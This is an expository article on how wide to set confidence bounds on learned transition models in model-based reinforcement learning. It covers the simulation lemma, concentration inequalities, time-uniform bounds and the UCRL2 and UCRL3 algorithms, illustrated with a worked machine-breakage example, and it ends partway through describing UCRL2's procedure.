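# How wide to set confidence bounds on learned transition models in reinforcement learning

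## What a bound on a learned transition model says and what it is used for

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that chooses actions, learns from experience which actions earn the most reward. A model-based agent first estimates how its environment responds to each action, then uses the estimate to plan. An estimate from limited data is always somewhat wrong, and a confidence bound is a limit on how wrong it may be. The agent's designer has to decide how wide to make the bound. The agent risks losing reward to errors it hasn't accounted for if the bound is too narrow, and keeps treating well-established estimates as uncertain if the bound is too wide.

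### Decision processes and counted models

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines it by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a probability $P(s'|s,a)$ of arriving in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward between 0 and 1 for each action in each state, and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, which multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Its value $V(s)$ is the expected total discounted reward from state $s$ onwards. Since no single reward exceeds 1, the value lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 for $\gamma = 0.9$. An agent that knows all the probabilities can compute the best policy without further experience,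 which is called "planning" here.

A learning agent has to estimate the transition probabilities itself, and the simplest way is to count. The agent in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes* (Strehl and Littman, 2008) keeps two counts for every state-action pair: how often it has taken the action in that state (the visit count $n$) and how often each next state followed. Dividing the second count by $n$ gives the transition model, the agent's estimate of the probability of each next state.

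Suppose an agent runs a machine that is either working or broken. Running it fast earns a reward of 1 per step, running it slowly earns 0.8, and a broken machine earns nothing from then on. The agent knows that slow running never breaks the machine, but not that fast running breaks it with probability 0.05 per step. It learns on a supply of identical machines, so it can continue after a breakage. With probability $0.95^{20}$, or about 36 per cent, it sees no breakage in its first 20 fast steps, and its transition model then estimates the breakage probability as zero. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent values fast running at 10 and slow running at 8, so it runs the machine fast. The true value of fast running is $1/(1 - 0.9 \times 0.95)$, or about 6.9, so the agent has chosen the worse policy, and it could not have detected this from the estimated probabilities alone.

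### The confidence set and its width

The agent could have seen from its sample size, 20 steps, that its estimate might be wrong. Twenty steps without a breakage are weak evidence against a breakage rate of 5 per cent and very strong evidence against a rate of 50 per cent. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) uses this idea in an algorithm called UCRL2. At intervals, the agent considers every decision process that is still plausible given its record. A process is plausible if, at each state-action pair, its next-state probabilities lie within a certain L1 distance of the observed frequencies. (UCRL2 estimates rewards in the same way, but here the rewards are known.) The L1 distance between two probability distributions is the sum of the absolute differences between them, and ranges from 0 to 2. For the machine, the estimated probabilities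 are 1 for "working" and 0 for "broken", the true ones are 0.95 and 0.05, and the L1 distance between them is 0.1.

The transition models that pass this comparison make up the confidence set. The set's width, or radius, is the maximum distance they may lie from the estimate. Each width has a failure probability $\delta$, the chance the designer accepts that the set excludes the true model. A bound is valid if the set contains the true model with probability at least $1-\delta$. This probability applies to the procedure for computing widths, over all the data the agent might have gathered, since any single set either contains the true model or does not. Strehl and Littman call confidence intervals admissible when each of them contains its true value.

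If the designer of the machine-running agent accepts a $\delta$ of 5 per cent, the agent can drop breakage rates above 13.9 per cent, since 20 clean steps would have less than a 5 per cent chance at those rates. The width is then about 0.28, because a breakage rate of 13.9 per cent instead of zero lowers the probability of "working" by 0.139 and raises that of "broken" by the same amount. A width of 0.1 would keep only rates up to 5 per cent, which is too narrow. If the true rate were 6 per cent, the agent would see 20 clean steps 29 per cent of the time, and its set would exclude the true rate each time. A width of 1 is valid but too wide, because it keeps breakage rates close to 50 per cent, at which 20 clean steps have a chance of about one in a million.

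An agent has many state-action pairs and recomputes its set repeatedly, so the guarantee has to hold for all pairs and all recomputed sets at once. Jaksch and colleagues choose their widths so that the set at step $t$ excludes the true process with probability at most $\delta/(15t^6)$. These probabilities sum to less than $\delta$, even over an infinite run.

### Lack of data and randomness

The agent cannot tell when the machine will break, for two unrelated reasons. It has too little data to know the breakage rate, and the environment is random, so even an agent that knew the rate to be exactly 5 per cent could not name the step at which the machine will break. Work on neural networks often uses the terms "epistemic" and "aleatoric" for these two kinds of uncertainty. More visits to the same state and action reduce only the first kind, which is what a confidence bound on a transition model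 measures.

Randomness does affect how fast the bound shrinks, though. Chen and colleagues give a Bernstein-type inequality for the error in the estimated average value of the next state. Its main term is the standard deviation of the next state's value, divided by the square root of the number of samples and multiplied by a factor that depends on $\delta$, so noisy actions need more visits than predictable ones for the same accuracy. The standard deviation is a property of the environment and the policy. For fast running it is about 1.5, since the next state is worth 6.9 if the machine works and 0 if it does not. More visits don't change this standard deviation, but they reduce the typical error in the estimated average from 0.34 after 20 visits to 0.034 after 2,000.

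An optimistic agent that mistakes randomness for lack of data will keep trying a noisy action long after there is nothing left to learn from it. The opposite mistake, as in the machine example, is to conclude from a short, uneventful record that the environment is predictable.

### From model error to value error

The width of a confidence bound is in units of probability, but the agent tries to maximize reward. The simulation lemma converts a bound on the error in the transition probabilities into a bound on the error in expected return. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) trace the lemma to Kearns and Singh's 2002 work on exploration and reproduce a short proof. For known rewards, the proof goes as follows.

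Let the transition model $\hat P$ lie within L1 distance $e$ of the true probabilities $P$ at every state-action pair. Fix any policy, and let $V$ be its true value and $\hat V$ its value according to the model. The value of a state is the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the average value of the next state. The immediate rewards are the same on both sides and cancel, which leaves

$$V(s) - \hat V(s) = \gamma \sum_{s'} \big(P(s'|s) - \hat P(s'|s)\big)\,V(s') \;+\; \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s'|s)\,\big(V(s') - \hat V(s')\big),$$

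where $P(s'|s)$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ when the policy picks the action.

The left-hand sum is the damage from one wrong prediction. Both distributions add up to 1, so subtracting the same constant from every $V(s')$ leaves the sum unchanged. The proof subtracts the midpoint of the value scale, $1/(2(1-\gamma))$, after which no value is further than $1/(2(1-\gamma))$ from zero. The sum is then at most $e/(2(1-\gamma))$. The right-hand sum is an average of value gaps at the next state, so it is at most $\Delta$, the largest gap at any state. Together,

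$$\Delta \le \frac{\gamma e}{2(1-\gamma)} + \gamma\Delta, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \Delta \le \frac{\gamma e}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

For $\gamma = 0.9$ and $e = 0.1$, one wrong prediction changes the value by at most 0.45. Over an effective horizon of $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$ steps, these errors can add up to 4.5, on a scale from 0 to 10. The error bound can therefore be nearly half the scale even when the model misplaces only 5 per cent of the probability at each step. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the horizon is squared in this bound, while reward errors have a milder effect because they are multiplied by only a single factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. An error of 0.1 in every reward changes the value by at most 1.

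The lemma overstates the damage when $e$ is large. Its recursion charges a fresh error at every step, even for that part of the probability which has already gone astray. Lobel and Parr track instead how much the true and the predicted state distributions still overlap. Two distributions at L1 distance $e$ share $1 - e/2$ of their probability, so after $t$ steps the overlap is at least $(1-e/2)^t$. The resulting bound,

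$$\Delta \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-e/2)},$$

is exact, in the sense that some environment attains it. Their example has two states, one that pays 1 and one that pays nothing for ever, and fast running of the machine reproduces it: the model promises 10, the truth is 6.9, and the gap of 3.1 is the largest that an L1 error of 0.1 can cause.

| Discount $\gamma$ | L1 error $e$ | Simulation lemma | Exact worst case | Largest possible value |
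|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 49.5 | 33.1 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 495 | 83.2 | 100 |

The two agree closely when errors are small, and Lobel and Parr show that the lemma is the best possible linear approximation as the error goes to zero. With a long horizon and a sizeable error, the lemma gives 495 on a scale that ends at 100, which is too loose to be informative, but the exact figure is also large. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) still builds on the lemma. It infers from Lobel and Parr's result that improvement has to come from training the model towards a different objective, since a sharper analysis would add little.

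So far the policy was fixed. When a planner uses the model to choose a policy, that policy can fall short of the best one by up to $2\Delta$, because the model may underestimate the value of the best policy and overestimate the value of the chosen one, each by up to $\Delta$. Planning also tends to favor policies whose values the model overestimates. In the machine example, the agent's model of slow running was correct, but the agent chose fast running because its model overestimated the value of doing so.

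If a valid confidence set has width $e$ at every state-action pair, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the lemma holds for every policy at once. Reducing the guaranteed error from 4.5 to 0.5 requires reducing the width from 0.1 to about 0.011, a factor of nine. Width is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the visit count, so this takes about 81 times as many visits to each pair.

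These worst-case figures can be pessimistic for two reasons. First, the harm from a wrong prediction depends on how much the values of the possible next states differ, so the same $e$ does almost no harm when the wrong next state is worth about as much as the right one. Second, the lemma takes $e$ as the largest error at any state-action pair, so a large error at one rarely visited pair can make the guarantee useless for a policy that never visits it. The 2022 survey addresses this second problem with another version of the lemma, which splits the error into one part for the model's bias and another for how far the policy departs from the one that collected the data.

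The same reasoning applies to harm. *Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape ($E^4$)* (2021), a paper on reinforcement learning under safety constraints, proves a simulation lemma showing that a sufficiently accurate model predicts both a policy's value and its expected cost to within the same tolerance.

### Three uses of a bound

An exploring agent uses the confidence set optimistically, acting as if the most favourable model in the set were true, so that it tries uncertain actions. Strehl and Littman argue that an action chosen this way is close to the best if its interval is tight, and that trying it is a good way to learn about it if the interval is loose.

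An agent that must plan from a fixed dataset uses the confidence set pessimistically. It acts as if an unfavourable model in the set were true, and so avoids uncertain actions. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, explains that such an agent is pessimistic rather than optimistic because its coverage of the environment depends on whoever collected the data, and it cannot improve that coverage.

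An agent under a safety limit uses the set to exclude every action that would break the limit under at least one model the data have not ruled out. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) formalises such limits as a constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximises its reward while keeping one or more other value functions above given thresholds.

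To compute an optimistic value, Jaksch and colleagues move probability equal to half the width onto the next state with the highest value and take it from the states with the lowest. A pessimist does the reverse. After 20 fast steps without a breakage, and with a width of 0.28, the optimist values fast running at 10 and keeps trying it. The pessimist assumes a breakage rate of 13.9 per cent, values fast running at 4.4 and runs the machine slowly. An agent limited to a breakage risk of 2 per cent per step must also refuse to run it fast. After 200 such steps, the highest plausible breakage rate would be 1.5 per cent. The pessimist would then value fast running at 8.8 and switch to it, and the safety limit would permit it.

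The effect of a bad width depends on whether the agent can still gather the data that would correct it. An exploring agent with too wide a bound wastes time on poor actions, but each trial adds to the visit count and narrows the bound. If the bound is too narrow, the agent may abandon the best action after a few unlucky results and never collect the data that would correct its estimate. With a fixed dataset, neither error can be corrected before the policy is used. If fast running breaks the machine once in a hundred steps, it is worth 9.2, but a pessimistic agent whose bound is too wide stays at 8. If the rate is one in twenty and the bound is too narrow, the agent gets 6.9 when it could have had 8. Under a safety limit, too wide a bound forbids useful actions, perhaps all of them, and may also prevent the trials that would show they are safe. Too narrow a bound permits an action that does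 harm, which more data may not undo.

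## Computing the width from visit counts

To compute a width from visit counts, a designer has to choose which error to bound, which inequality to use, how to divide the failure probability among the state-action pairs, and how to account for the agent choosing its own sample sizes. Published formulas differ a lot because they reflect different choices. For an agent with $S = 6$ states and $A = 2$ actions that has taken $t = 1000$ steps and visited one pair $n = 100$ times, with $\delta = 0.05$, the formulas below give L1 widths for that pair from 0.38 to 3.1, although the L1 distance between two distributions is never more than 2.

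### What to bound

The most cautious choice is to bound the L1 distance between the estimated and the true next-state distribution. Such a bound stays useful whatever the agent later does with the model, including planning for a new reward. The designer can also bound each transition probability separately, or bound only the error in the average value of the next state, which is the single number that entered the proof of the simulation lemma. *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) has all three widths side by side:

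$$\text{value error: } 2\sqrt{\frac{vL}{n}} + \frac{14HL}{3n}, \qquad \text{one probability } p\text{: } 2\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)L}{n}} + \frac{2L}{3n}, \qquad \text{L1 distance: } 2\sqrt{\frac{SL}{n}}.$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $v$ is the variance of the next state's value, $T$ is the total number of steps, and $L = \ln(5SAT/\delta)$. Only the L1 width has $S$ outside the logarithm.

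The width of a bound grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of possible errors it must cover at once. The L1 distance between two distributions is twice the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of next states. Six states have $2^6 - 2 = 62$ such sets, excluding the empty set and the full one, so an L1 bound must cover 62 possible errors. A bound on each probability must cover 6, and a bound on the value error must cover one. With 100 states, the logarithms of these three numbers are about 69, 4.6 and 0.

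### Which inequality to use

Hoeffding's inequality is the simplest. For $n$ independent draws between 0 and 1, the chance that their average lies $\varepsilon$ or more from the true mean is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives the width

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The inequality requires only that the draws be bounded and independent. Successive next states from the same state-action pair meet these conditions because of the Markov property, as long as the environment does not change.

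Weissman's inequality extends this to the whole distribution. Mardia, Jiao and colleagues (2018), in *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions*, state it as

$$\Pr\big(\|\hat P - P\|_1 \ge \varepsilon\big) \le (2^S - 2)\,e^{-n\varphi\varepsilon^2/4},$$

where $\varphi$ is at least 2 and depends on the true distribution. With $\varphi = 2$ it follows from Hoeffding's inequality. If the L1 distance is at least $\varepsilon$, then the estimate must overstate the probability of some set of next states by at least $\varepsilon/2$. For any one set this has a chance of at most $e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}$, and there are $2^S - 2$ sets. Solving for the width gives

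$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln\big((2^S-2)/\delta\big)}{n}},$$

which is 0.38 for the example pair. When nearly all the probability sits on one next state, $\varphi$ is larger. For the machine that breaks 5 per cent of the time it is 3.27, which would make the width 22 per cent narrower. But the agent would have to know the breakage rate to use this figure.

Bernstein's inequality uses the variance. A next state with true probability $q$ either occurs or does not, so the variance of one observation is $q(1-q)$, and the width is

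$$|\hat p - q| \le \sqrt{\frac{2q(1-q)\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{3n}.$$

The variance depends on $q$, which is unknown. One remedy is to test each candidate $q$ using its own variance and keep those that satisfy the inequality. The other is to use the sample variance, as in UCRL2B, a variant of UCRL2 from *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (2020). The sample variance is itself uncertain, so a standard form of this "empirical" inequality has a final term about seven times as large.

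A bound based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence avoids the approximation in both. For a single next state the divergence is

$$\mathrm{kl}(\hat p, q) = \hat p \ln\frac{\hat p}{q} + (1-\hat p)\ln\frac{1-\hat p}{1-q},$$

and the agent keeps every $q$ for which $\mathrm{kl}(\hat p, q) \le \ln(2/\delta)/n$. There is no closed formula for the end points, but a few steps of bisection find them. The limit of 13.9 per cent on the machine's breakage rate after 20 clean steps was a one-sided KL bound. Hoeffding's inequality would have given 27 per cent from the same record.

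The table shows how far the true probability can exceed the observed frequency under each inequality. The calculations split a $\delta$ of 0.05 equally among the example's 72 transition probabilities.

| Times the next state occurred | Hoeffding | Bernstein | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.077 |
| 50 of 100 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 0 of 1,000 | 0.063 | 0.021 | 0.0079 |
| 500 of 1,000 | 0.063 | 0.065 | 0.063 |

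For a next state that occurs half the time, the choice of bound hardly matters, though Bernstein's extra term makes it slightly the widest. For rare next states, the Bernstein and KL widths shrink roughly as $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. Most transition probabilities in a large environment are zero or close to it, so rare next states offer most of the possible reduction in width. The Bernstein bound needs a fair amount of data to improve much on Hoeffding's. After 100 visits it is only slightly narrower, while the KL bound is already less than half as wide as Hoeffding's.

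The KL advantage doesn't carry over automatically to a whole distribution. The classical "method of types" bound multiplies $e^{-n\varepsilon}$ by $\binom{n+S-1}{S-1}$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the divergence between the estimated and the true distribution. Mardia and colleagues reduce this factor by a recursion that removes one next state at a time. For six next states and 100 visits, it falls from about $10^8$ to about 21,000. Pinsker's inequality, by which the L1 distance is at most the square root of twice the divergence, turns these bounds into L1 widths of 0.65 and 0.51, both wider than Weissman's 0.38. An agent that plans with the divergence itself may still gain, because a divergence bound constrains the probabilities of rare next states more tightly than an L1 bound does, but Weissman's inequality is the better choice here if only an L1 width is needed.

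Their analysis also shows that some dependence on $S$ is unavoidable when bounding a whole distribution. When $P$ is uniform and $n$ is at least $15S$, the expected divergence is at least $(S-1)/(2n)$, while its standard deviation is only of order $\sqrt S/n$. With many states, most of the width therefore covers the expected sampling error, and little of it covers unusually large errors. Reducing $\delta$ therefore adds little width. With 100 states, reducing it from 5 per cent to 0.05 per cent widens Weissman's bound by about 3 per cent.

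### Sharing the failure probability among pairs

A width of 0.38 fails for the example pair at most 5 per cent of the time, but the agent plans with all 12 pairs. If each bound failed 5 per cent of the time and the failures were independent, at least one bound would fail 46 per cent of the time.

By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, whether or not the events are independent. If each of the 12 bounds has a failure probability of $\delta/12$, they all hold with probability at least $1-\delta$. Replacing $\delta$ with $\delta/12$ in Weissman's formula increases the width from 0.38 to 0.44.

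Covering all the pairs at once widens the bounds only slightly, because the number of pairs enters only through a logarithm. A million pairs with six possible next states each would need a width of 0.65. The designer can also split $\delta$ unequally, giving a smaller failure probability to pairs whose errors could do more harm, as long as the probabilities sum to at most $\delta$.

### Covering every visit count

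The width of 0.44 still assumes that the sample size of 100 was fixed in advance. But a learning agent returns to actions that have gone well and drops those that have gone badly, so the visit count at step 1000 depends on the same outcomes that the bound is about. If the agent drops an action after an unlucky run, the estimate keeps the error from that run because no new samples correct it.

The bound has to hold at every visit count $n$ simultaneously, which a fixed-sample width does not guarantee. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the error of an average repeatedly exceeds any constant multiple of $1/\sqrt n$. If the agent keeps sampling forever, a width that shrinks exactly as $1/\sqrt n$ will therefore fail at some visit count with probability one.

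The straightforward way is to take another union bound, over visit counts. *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* does this, which is why $T$ appears in the logarithm $L$. For the example agent, covering 12 pairs at every count up to 1000 raises Weissman's width from 0.44 to 0.57.

UCRL2 goes much further. Jaksch and colleagues set its radius at step $t$ to

$$\sqrt{\frac{14\,S\,\ln(2At/\delta)}{n}}.$$

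In the example, the radius is 3.1, so UCRL2's confidence set for this pair contains every possible distribution. With $t$ held at 1000, the set starts to exclude distributions only after about 237 visits, when the radius falls to 2.

Two things make this radius so large. The first is that the algorithm allows a failure probability of only $\delta/(15t^6)$ at step $t$. The regret proof uses the sixth power, but a designer who only wants a valid bound doesn't need it. In the proof, failures in the first $T^{1/4}$ steps can reduce total reward by at most $\sqrt T$, and the high power makes the chance of any later failure less than $\delta/(12T^{5/4})$, which is small enough to sum over all possible run lengths $T$.

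The other is a simplification of the formula. Spreading $\delta/(15t^6)$ over 12 pairs and up to 1000 visit counts and using the result directly in Weissman's formula gives a width of 1.10. The published radius is nearly three times as wide because it replaces a sum by a product. The exact logarithm is roughly $S\ln 2 + 7\ln t$ plus smaller terms, about 61 in the example. The closed form uses $7S\ln(2At/\delta)$, about 474, which multiplies the term for covering all times by the number of states. Up to logarithms, this doesn't change the rate at which regret grows with $S$ and $T$, but it makes a large difference to an agent with 100 observations. The L1 width in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* has the same product form with smaller constants, and comes to 1.8 for the example.

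Even the plain union bound over visit counts is wider than necessary, because it treats the estimates after 99 and after 100 visits as unrelated risks when they share 99 observations. Time-uniform bounds exploit this overlap. In *Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, Bourel, Maillard and Talebi (2020) derive such bounds in two ways for an algorithm called UCRL3.

Peeling divides the visit counts into blocks, each ending at a count 1.12 times the end of the previous one, and uses a single bound for each block. There are about 41 blocks up to 100 visits and 61 up to 1000, so the union bound has far fewer terms than it would with one per visit count, and their number grows only with $\ln n$. In exchange, the logarithm in the width is multiplied by 1.12.

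The method of mixtures needs no blocks at all. Let $D_n$ be the sum of the first $n$ deviations from the true mean, for draws between 0 and 1, and let $\sigma = 1/2$. For any fixed number $\lambda$, the quantity

$$M_n^\lambda = \exp\!\big(\lambda D_n - \lambda^2\sigma^2 n/2\big)$$

starts at 1 and never rises on average, like a gambler's wealth in a game with no edge in his favour. The chance that such a process ever reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. This already covers all visit counts, but each $\lambda$ gives a good bound only near one particular count. The method therefore averages $M_n^\lambda$ over values of $\lambda$ drawn from a normal distribution with variance $1/\sigma^2$. The average has the same property, and the integral works out as

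$$M_n = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n+1}}\exp\!\left(\frac{D_n^2}{2\sigma^2(n+1)}\right).$$

Requiring $M_n < 1/\delta$ and solving for the error $|D_n|/n$ gives a width that holds at every $n$ with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2(1+1/n)\ln\big(\sqrt{n+1}/\delta\big)}{n}}.$$

The same argument works for the L1 distance if we apply this bound to sets of next states, as in Weissman's inequality. The 62 sets form 31 complementary pairs, and the bound covers both sets in a pair because it limits errors in both directions. For the example agent the width is 0.48, and the guarantee holds for all 12 state-action pairs at every visit count, however large.

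| What the L1 width covers | Width at $n = 100$ |
|---|---|
| One pair, visit count fixed in advance (Weissman) | 0.38 |
| All 12 pairs, visit counts fixed in advance | 0.44 |
| All pairs, every visit count, by mixtures | 0.48 |
| All pairs, every visit count up to 1000, by a union bound | 0.57 |
| UCRL2's failure probabilities, put directly into Weissman's formula | 1.10 |
| UCRL2's published radius | 3.08 |

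Fully protecting against the agent's own choice of sample sizes therefore widens the bound by about 10 per cent. Since width falls as $1/\sqrt n$, narrowing the bound from 3.08 to 0.48 has the same effect as making about 40 times as many visits.

### Bounding only the value error

All these L1 widths still grow with the number of states. Suppose there are 100 states and the discount factor is 0.9, so values lie between 0 and 10. After 100 visits to each of the 200 state-action pairs, the Weissman width that covers all pairs at once is 1.25. The error in the average next-state value can be as large as the L1 distance multiplied by half the range of values, which gives 6.2.

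Suppose the designer fixes a value function $V$ before seeing any data. The value of the next state is then a random number between 0 and 10, and its estimated average is the average of 100 draws. Hoeffding's inequality limits the error to 2.1, regardless of how many states there are or how the values are spread over them.

| Number of states | Value error by way of the L1 width | Value error by Hoeffding, for fixed $V$ |
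|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 6.2 | 2.1 |
| 1000 | 10 (no information) | 2.4 |

The slow growth in the last column comes from the union bound over more pairs. Bernstein's inequality gives a tighter bound if the next state's value varies little. With the standard deviation of 1.5 from the machine example, the error for 100 states is at most 0.94. This figure assumes a known variance and fixed visit counts, and widths that assume neither can be far larger. The value-error width in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* has a second term that alone is 7.8 for 100 states, $H = 10$, $T = 1000$ and $n = 100$. This term falls as $1/n$, so it matters mostly in the first several hundred visits.

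The argument breaks down if $V$ depends on the data. Suppose that the next state is equally likely to be any of 100 states, and that $V$ assigns 10 to each state that occurred at least twice in 100 visits and 0 to the rest. About 26 states will have occurred at least twice, so the true average of $V$ is about 2.6. But those states account for about 63 of the 100 observations, so the estimated average is about 6.3. The error of 3.7 is well beyond the bound of 2.1 from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds only for a $V$ fixed in advance. Here $V$ was chosen to pick out the set of next states with the largest error, and only an L1 bound covers all such sets.

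A planning agent does something similar, if less extreme. It computes its value function from the estimated model, so states that happened to follow good actions too often raise the values that the agent then averages with the same inflated frequencies. One way out is to split the error. Let $V^*$ be the value function of the best policy in the true environment, and $\hat V$ the one the agent computed. Then

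$$\sum_{s'}(\hat P - P)(s')\,\hat V(s') = \sum_{s'}(\hat P - P)(s')\,V^*(s') + \sum_{s'}(\hat P - P)(s')\,\big(\hat V - V^*\big)(s').$$

$V^*$ is unknown, but it doesn't depend on the data, so the bound for a fixed function applies to the left-hand sum. The right-hand sum is a product of two errors that both shrink as data accumulate, so a cruder bound is enough, such as one on each transition probability. This does bring back some dependence on $S$ when visits are few. In a Bayesian analysis, the environment itself is random and $V^*$ depends on the transition probabilities, so *Information-Theoretic Confidence Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a separate result that holds despite this dependence.

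### A refined bound on each transition probability

UCRL3 bounds each transition probability separately, which keeps a set of models for the agent to plan with and avoids the $2^S$ sets of next states. Let $\hat p$ be the observed frequency of one next state. UCRL3 keeps a candidate probability $q$ only if it passes a Bernstein test, made time-uniform by peeling,

$$|\hat p - q| \le \sqrt{\frac{2q(1-q)\,\ell_n}{n}} + \frac{\ell_n}{3n}, \qquad \ell_n = 1.12\,\ln\frac{\ln(n)\,\ln(1.12\,n)}{(\ln 1.12)^2\,\delta'},$$

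and also a test derived by the method of mixtures,

$$|\hat p - q| \le \beta_n\sqrt{g(q)}, \qquad \beta_n = \sqrt{\frac{2(1+1/n)\ln(\sqrt{n+1}/\delta')}{n}}, \qquad g(q) = \frac{1/2 - q}{\ln(1/q - 1)}.$$

The failure probability for each test is $\delta' = \delta/\big(SA(3+3S)\big)$, which leaves part of $\delta$ for the reward bounds. The function $g(q)$ replaces the $\sigma^2 = 1/4$ of the general formula. It equals 1/4 at $q = 1/2$ and is smaller elsewhere, because events that are rare or nearly certain fluctuate less. For $q$ above one half, Bourel and colleagues prove that the limit on how far $\hat p$ can exceed $q$ may use the still smaller $q(1-q)$. The function $g$ makes the same correction as $\varphi$ in Weissman's inequality, since $g = 1/(2\varphi)$, but $\varphi$ was unusable because it required the true distribution, whereas the agent can evaluate $g$ at each candidate $q$.

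For the example agent the two tests allow the following distances between $\hat p$ and $q$:

| Candidate $q$ | Bernstein, $n=100$ | Mixtures, $n=100$ | Bernstein, $n=1000$ | Mixtures, $n=1000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.077 |
| 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.048 | 0.061 |
| 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.026 | 0.051 |

UCRL3 applies both tests because neither is always stricter. The mixture test is stricter for common next states and small samples, and the Bernstein test is stricter for rare next states and large samples. An L1 radius limits the error of any single probability to half the radius. After 100 visits, UCRL2's radius of 3.1 doesn't limit any single probability, since half of it is more than 1.

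Separate bounds also adapt to how many next states really occur. Bourel and colleagues define the local effective support of a pair as

$$\Big(\sum_{s'}\sqrt{P(s'|s,a)\,\big(1-P(s'|s,a)\big)}\Big)^2,$$

which is always smaller than the number of next states with positive probability. Adding up the main Bernstein terms over all next states gives an L1 width with this quantity where other L1 widths have $S$. In RiverSwim, a standard test environment in which the states form a chain and the agent moves between neighbours, its largest value is 1.40 whether the chain has 6 states or 100. An agent with UCRL2's radius must allow for transitions from any state to any other.

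The saving is incomplete because every next state that the agent has never observed still has a small upper limit on its probability, of order $1/n$. With many states and few visits, these limits add up to a large probability, which an optimistic planner can move to the best state. UCRL3 therefore also changes the planner to include unobserved next states only as needed to stay close to optimistic. In Bourel and colleagues' experiments, the tighter bounds and the changed planner both contributed to the lower regret.

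Cohen, Kontorovich and Wolfer derive a bound on the total variation distance, which is half the L1 distance, that adapts to the number of next states. Bourel and colleagues thought such a bound would be hard to derive for the L1 distance. The bound assumes nothing about the distribution, which may have infinitely many outcomes, and its width is computed entirely from the data. The width depends mainly on the half-norm of the observed frequencies, $\big(\sum\sqrt{\hat p}\big)^2$. This equals the number of observed outcomes if they are all equally frequent, and is close to 1 if one of them dominates.

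### How narrow a bound can be in theory

Whether a width can avoid the extra factor of $S$ depends on what the agent will use the model for. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, study an agent that explores first and learns the reward afterwards. Exploration has to be good enough for a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best in expected total reward. If the reward comes from a limited list, whose length is polynomial in $S$, $A$ and the episode length $H$, the number of episodes needed is of order

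$$\frac{SAH^3}{\epsilon^2},$$

leaving out logarithms and terms that matter less as $\epsilon$ shrinks. This is the same order as for a single reward. A union bound over the list explains why the list costs so little. If the reward can be anything at all, the number is of order $S^2AH^3/\epsilon^2$.

The larger number was already attainable, but it was unclear whether any method could beat it when transition probabilities may differ from one step of the episode to the next. Ridel and Cohen prove that none can, up to logarithmic factors. A model that has to serve every possible reward therefore needs about $S$ times as much data, so the $\sqrt S$ in an L1 width is appropriate for that guarantee but unnecessary for an agent with a known reward.

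Chen and colleagues report that researchers settled the corresponding limits for counted states only very recently, and only for several major kinds of decision process. Earlier results were often sharp only for enormous samples. According to their monograph, model-based methods now reach the optimal rate even with very little data, whether the agent explores, learns from a fixed dataset or queries a simulator.

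The thresholds come from the terms that such rates leave out. In the problem with a limited list of rewards, the best earlier method had an additional term of order $S^4A^4H^6/\epsilon$, which Ridel and Cohen reduce to $S^2AH^4/\epsilon$. For 6 states, 2 actions and episodes of 10 steps, with a total reward of at most 10 and ignoring constants and logarithms, the old term dominates until the permitted error falls below about 0.0000006, and the new one until it falls below about 0.017. An optimal rate also leaves out constants, and the gap between 0.48 and 3.08 in the example consists of constants and logarithms, apart from the factor of $S$ by which UCRL2's closed form multiplies the logarithm of $t$. For an agent with a few hundred visits per pair, the time-uniform formulas of 2020 are a better guide to the width than the rates of 2026.

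## Exploring with a bound that is too wide

An exploring agent whose bound is too wide spends more time on poor actions before the bound narrows. If its formula makes the bound three times as wide, the agent needs about nine times as many visits to rule out the same models.

### The optimistic procedure

An agent running UCRL2, the algorithm whose radius came to 3.1 in the running example, repeats four steps:

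1. It builds the confidence set from its visit counts and observed frequencies, along with a range of plausible average rewards for each state-action pair.
2. It finds the policy with the highest value that any model in the set allows, by a method called extended value iteration.
3. It follows that policy until it has doubled its visit count at some state-action pair.
4. It adds the new observations to its counts and starts again.

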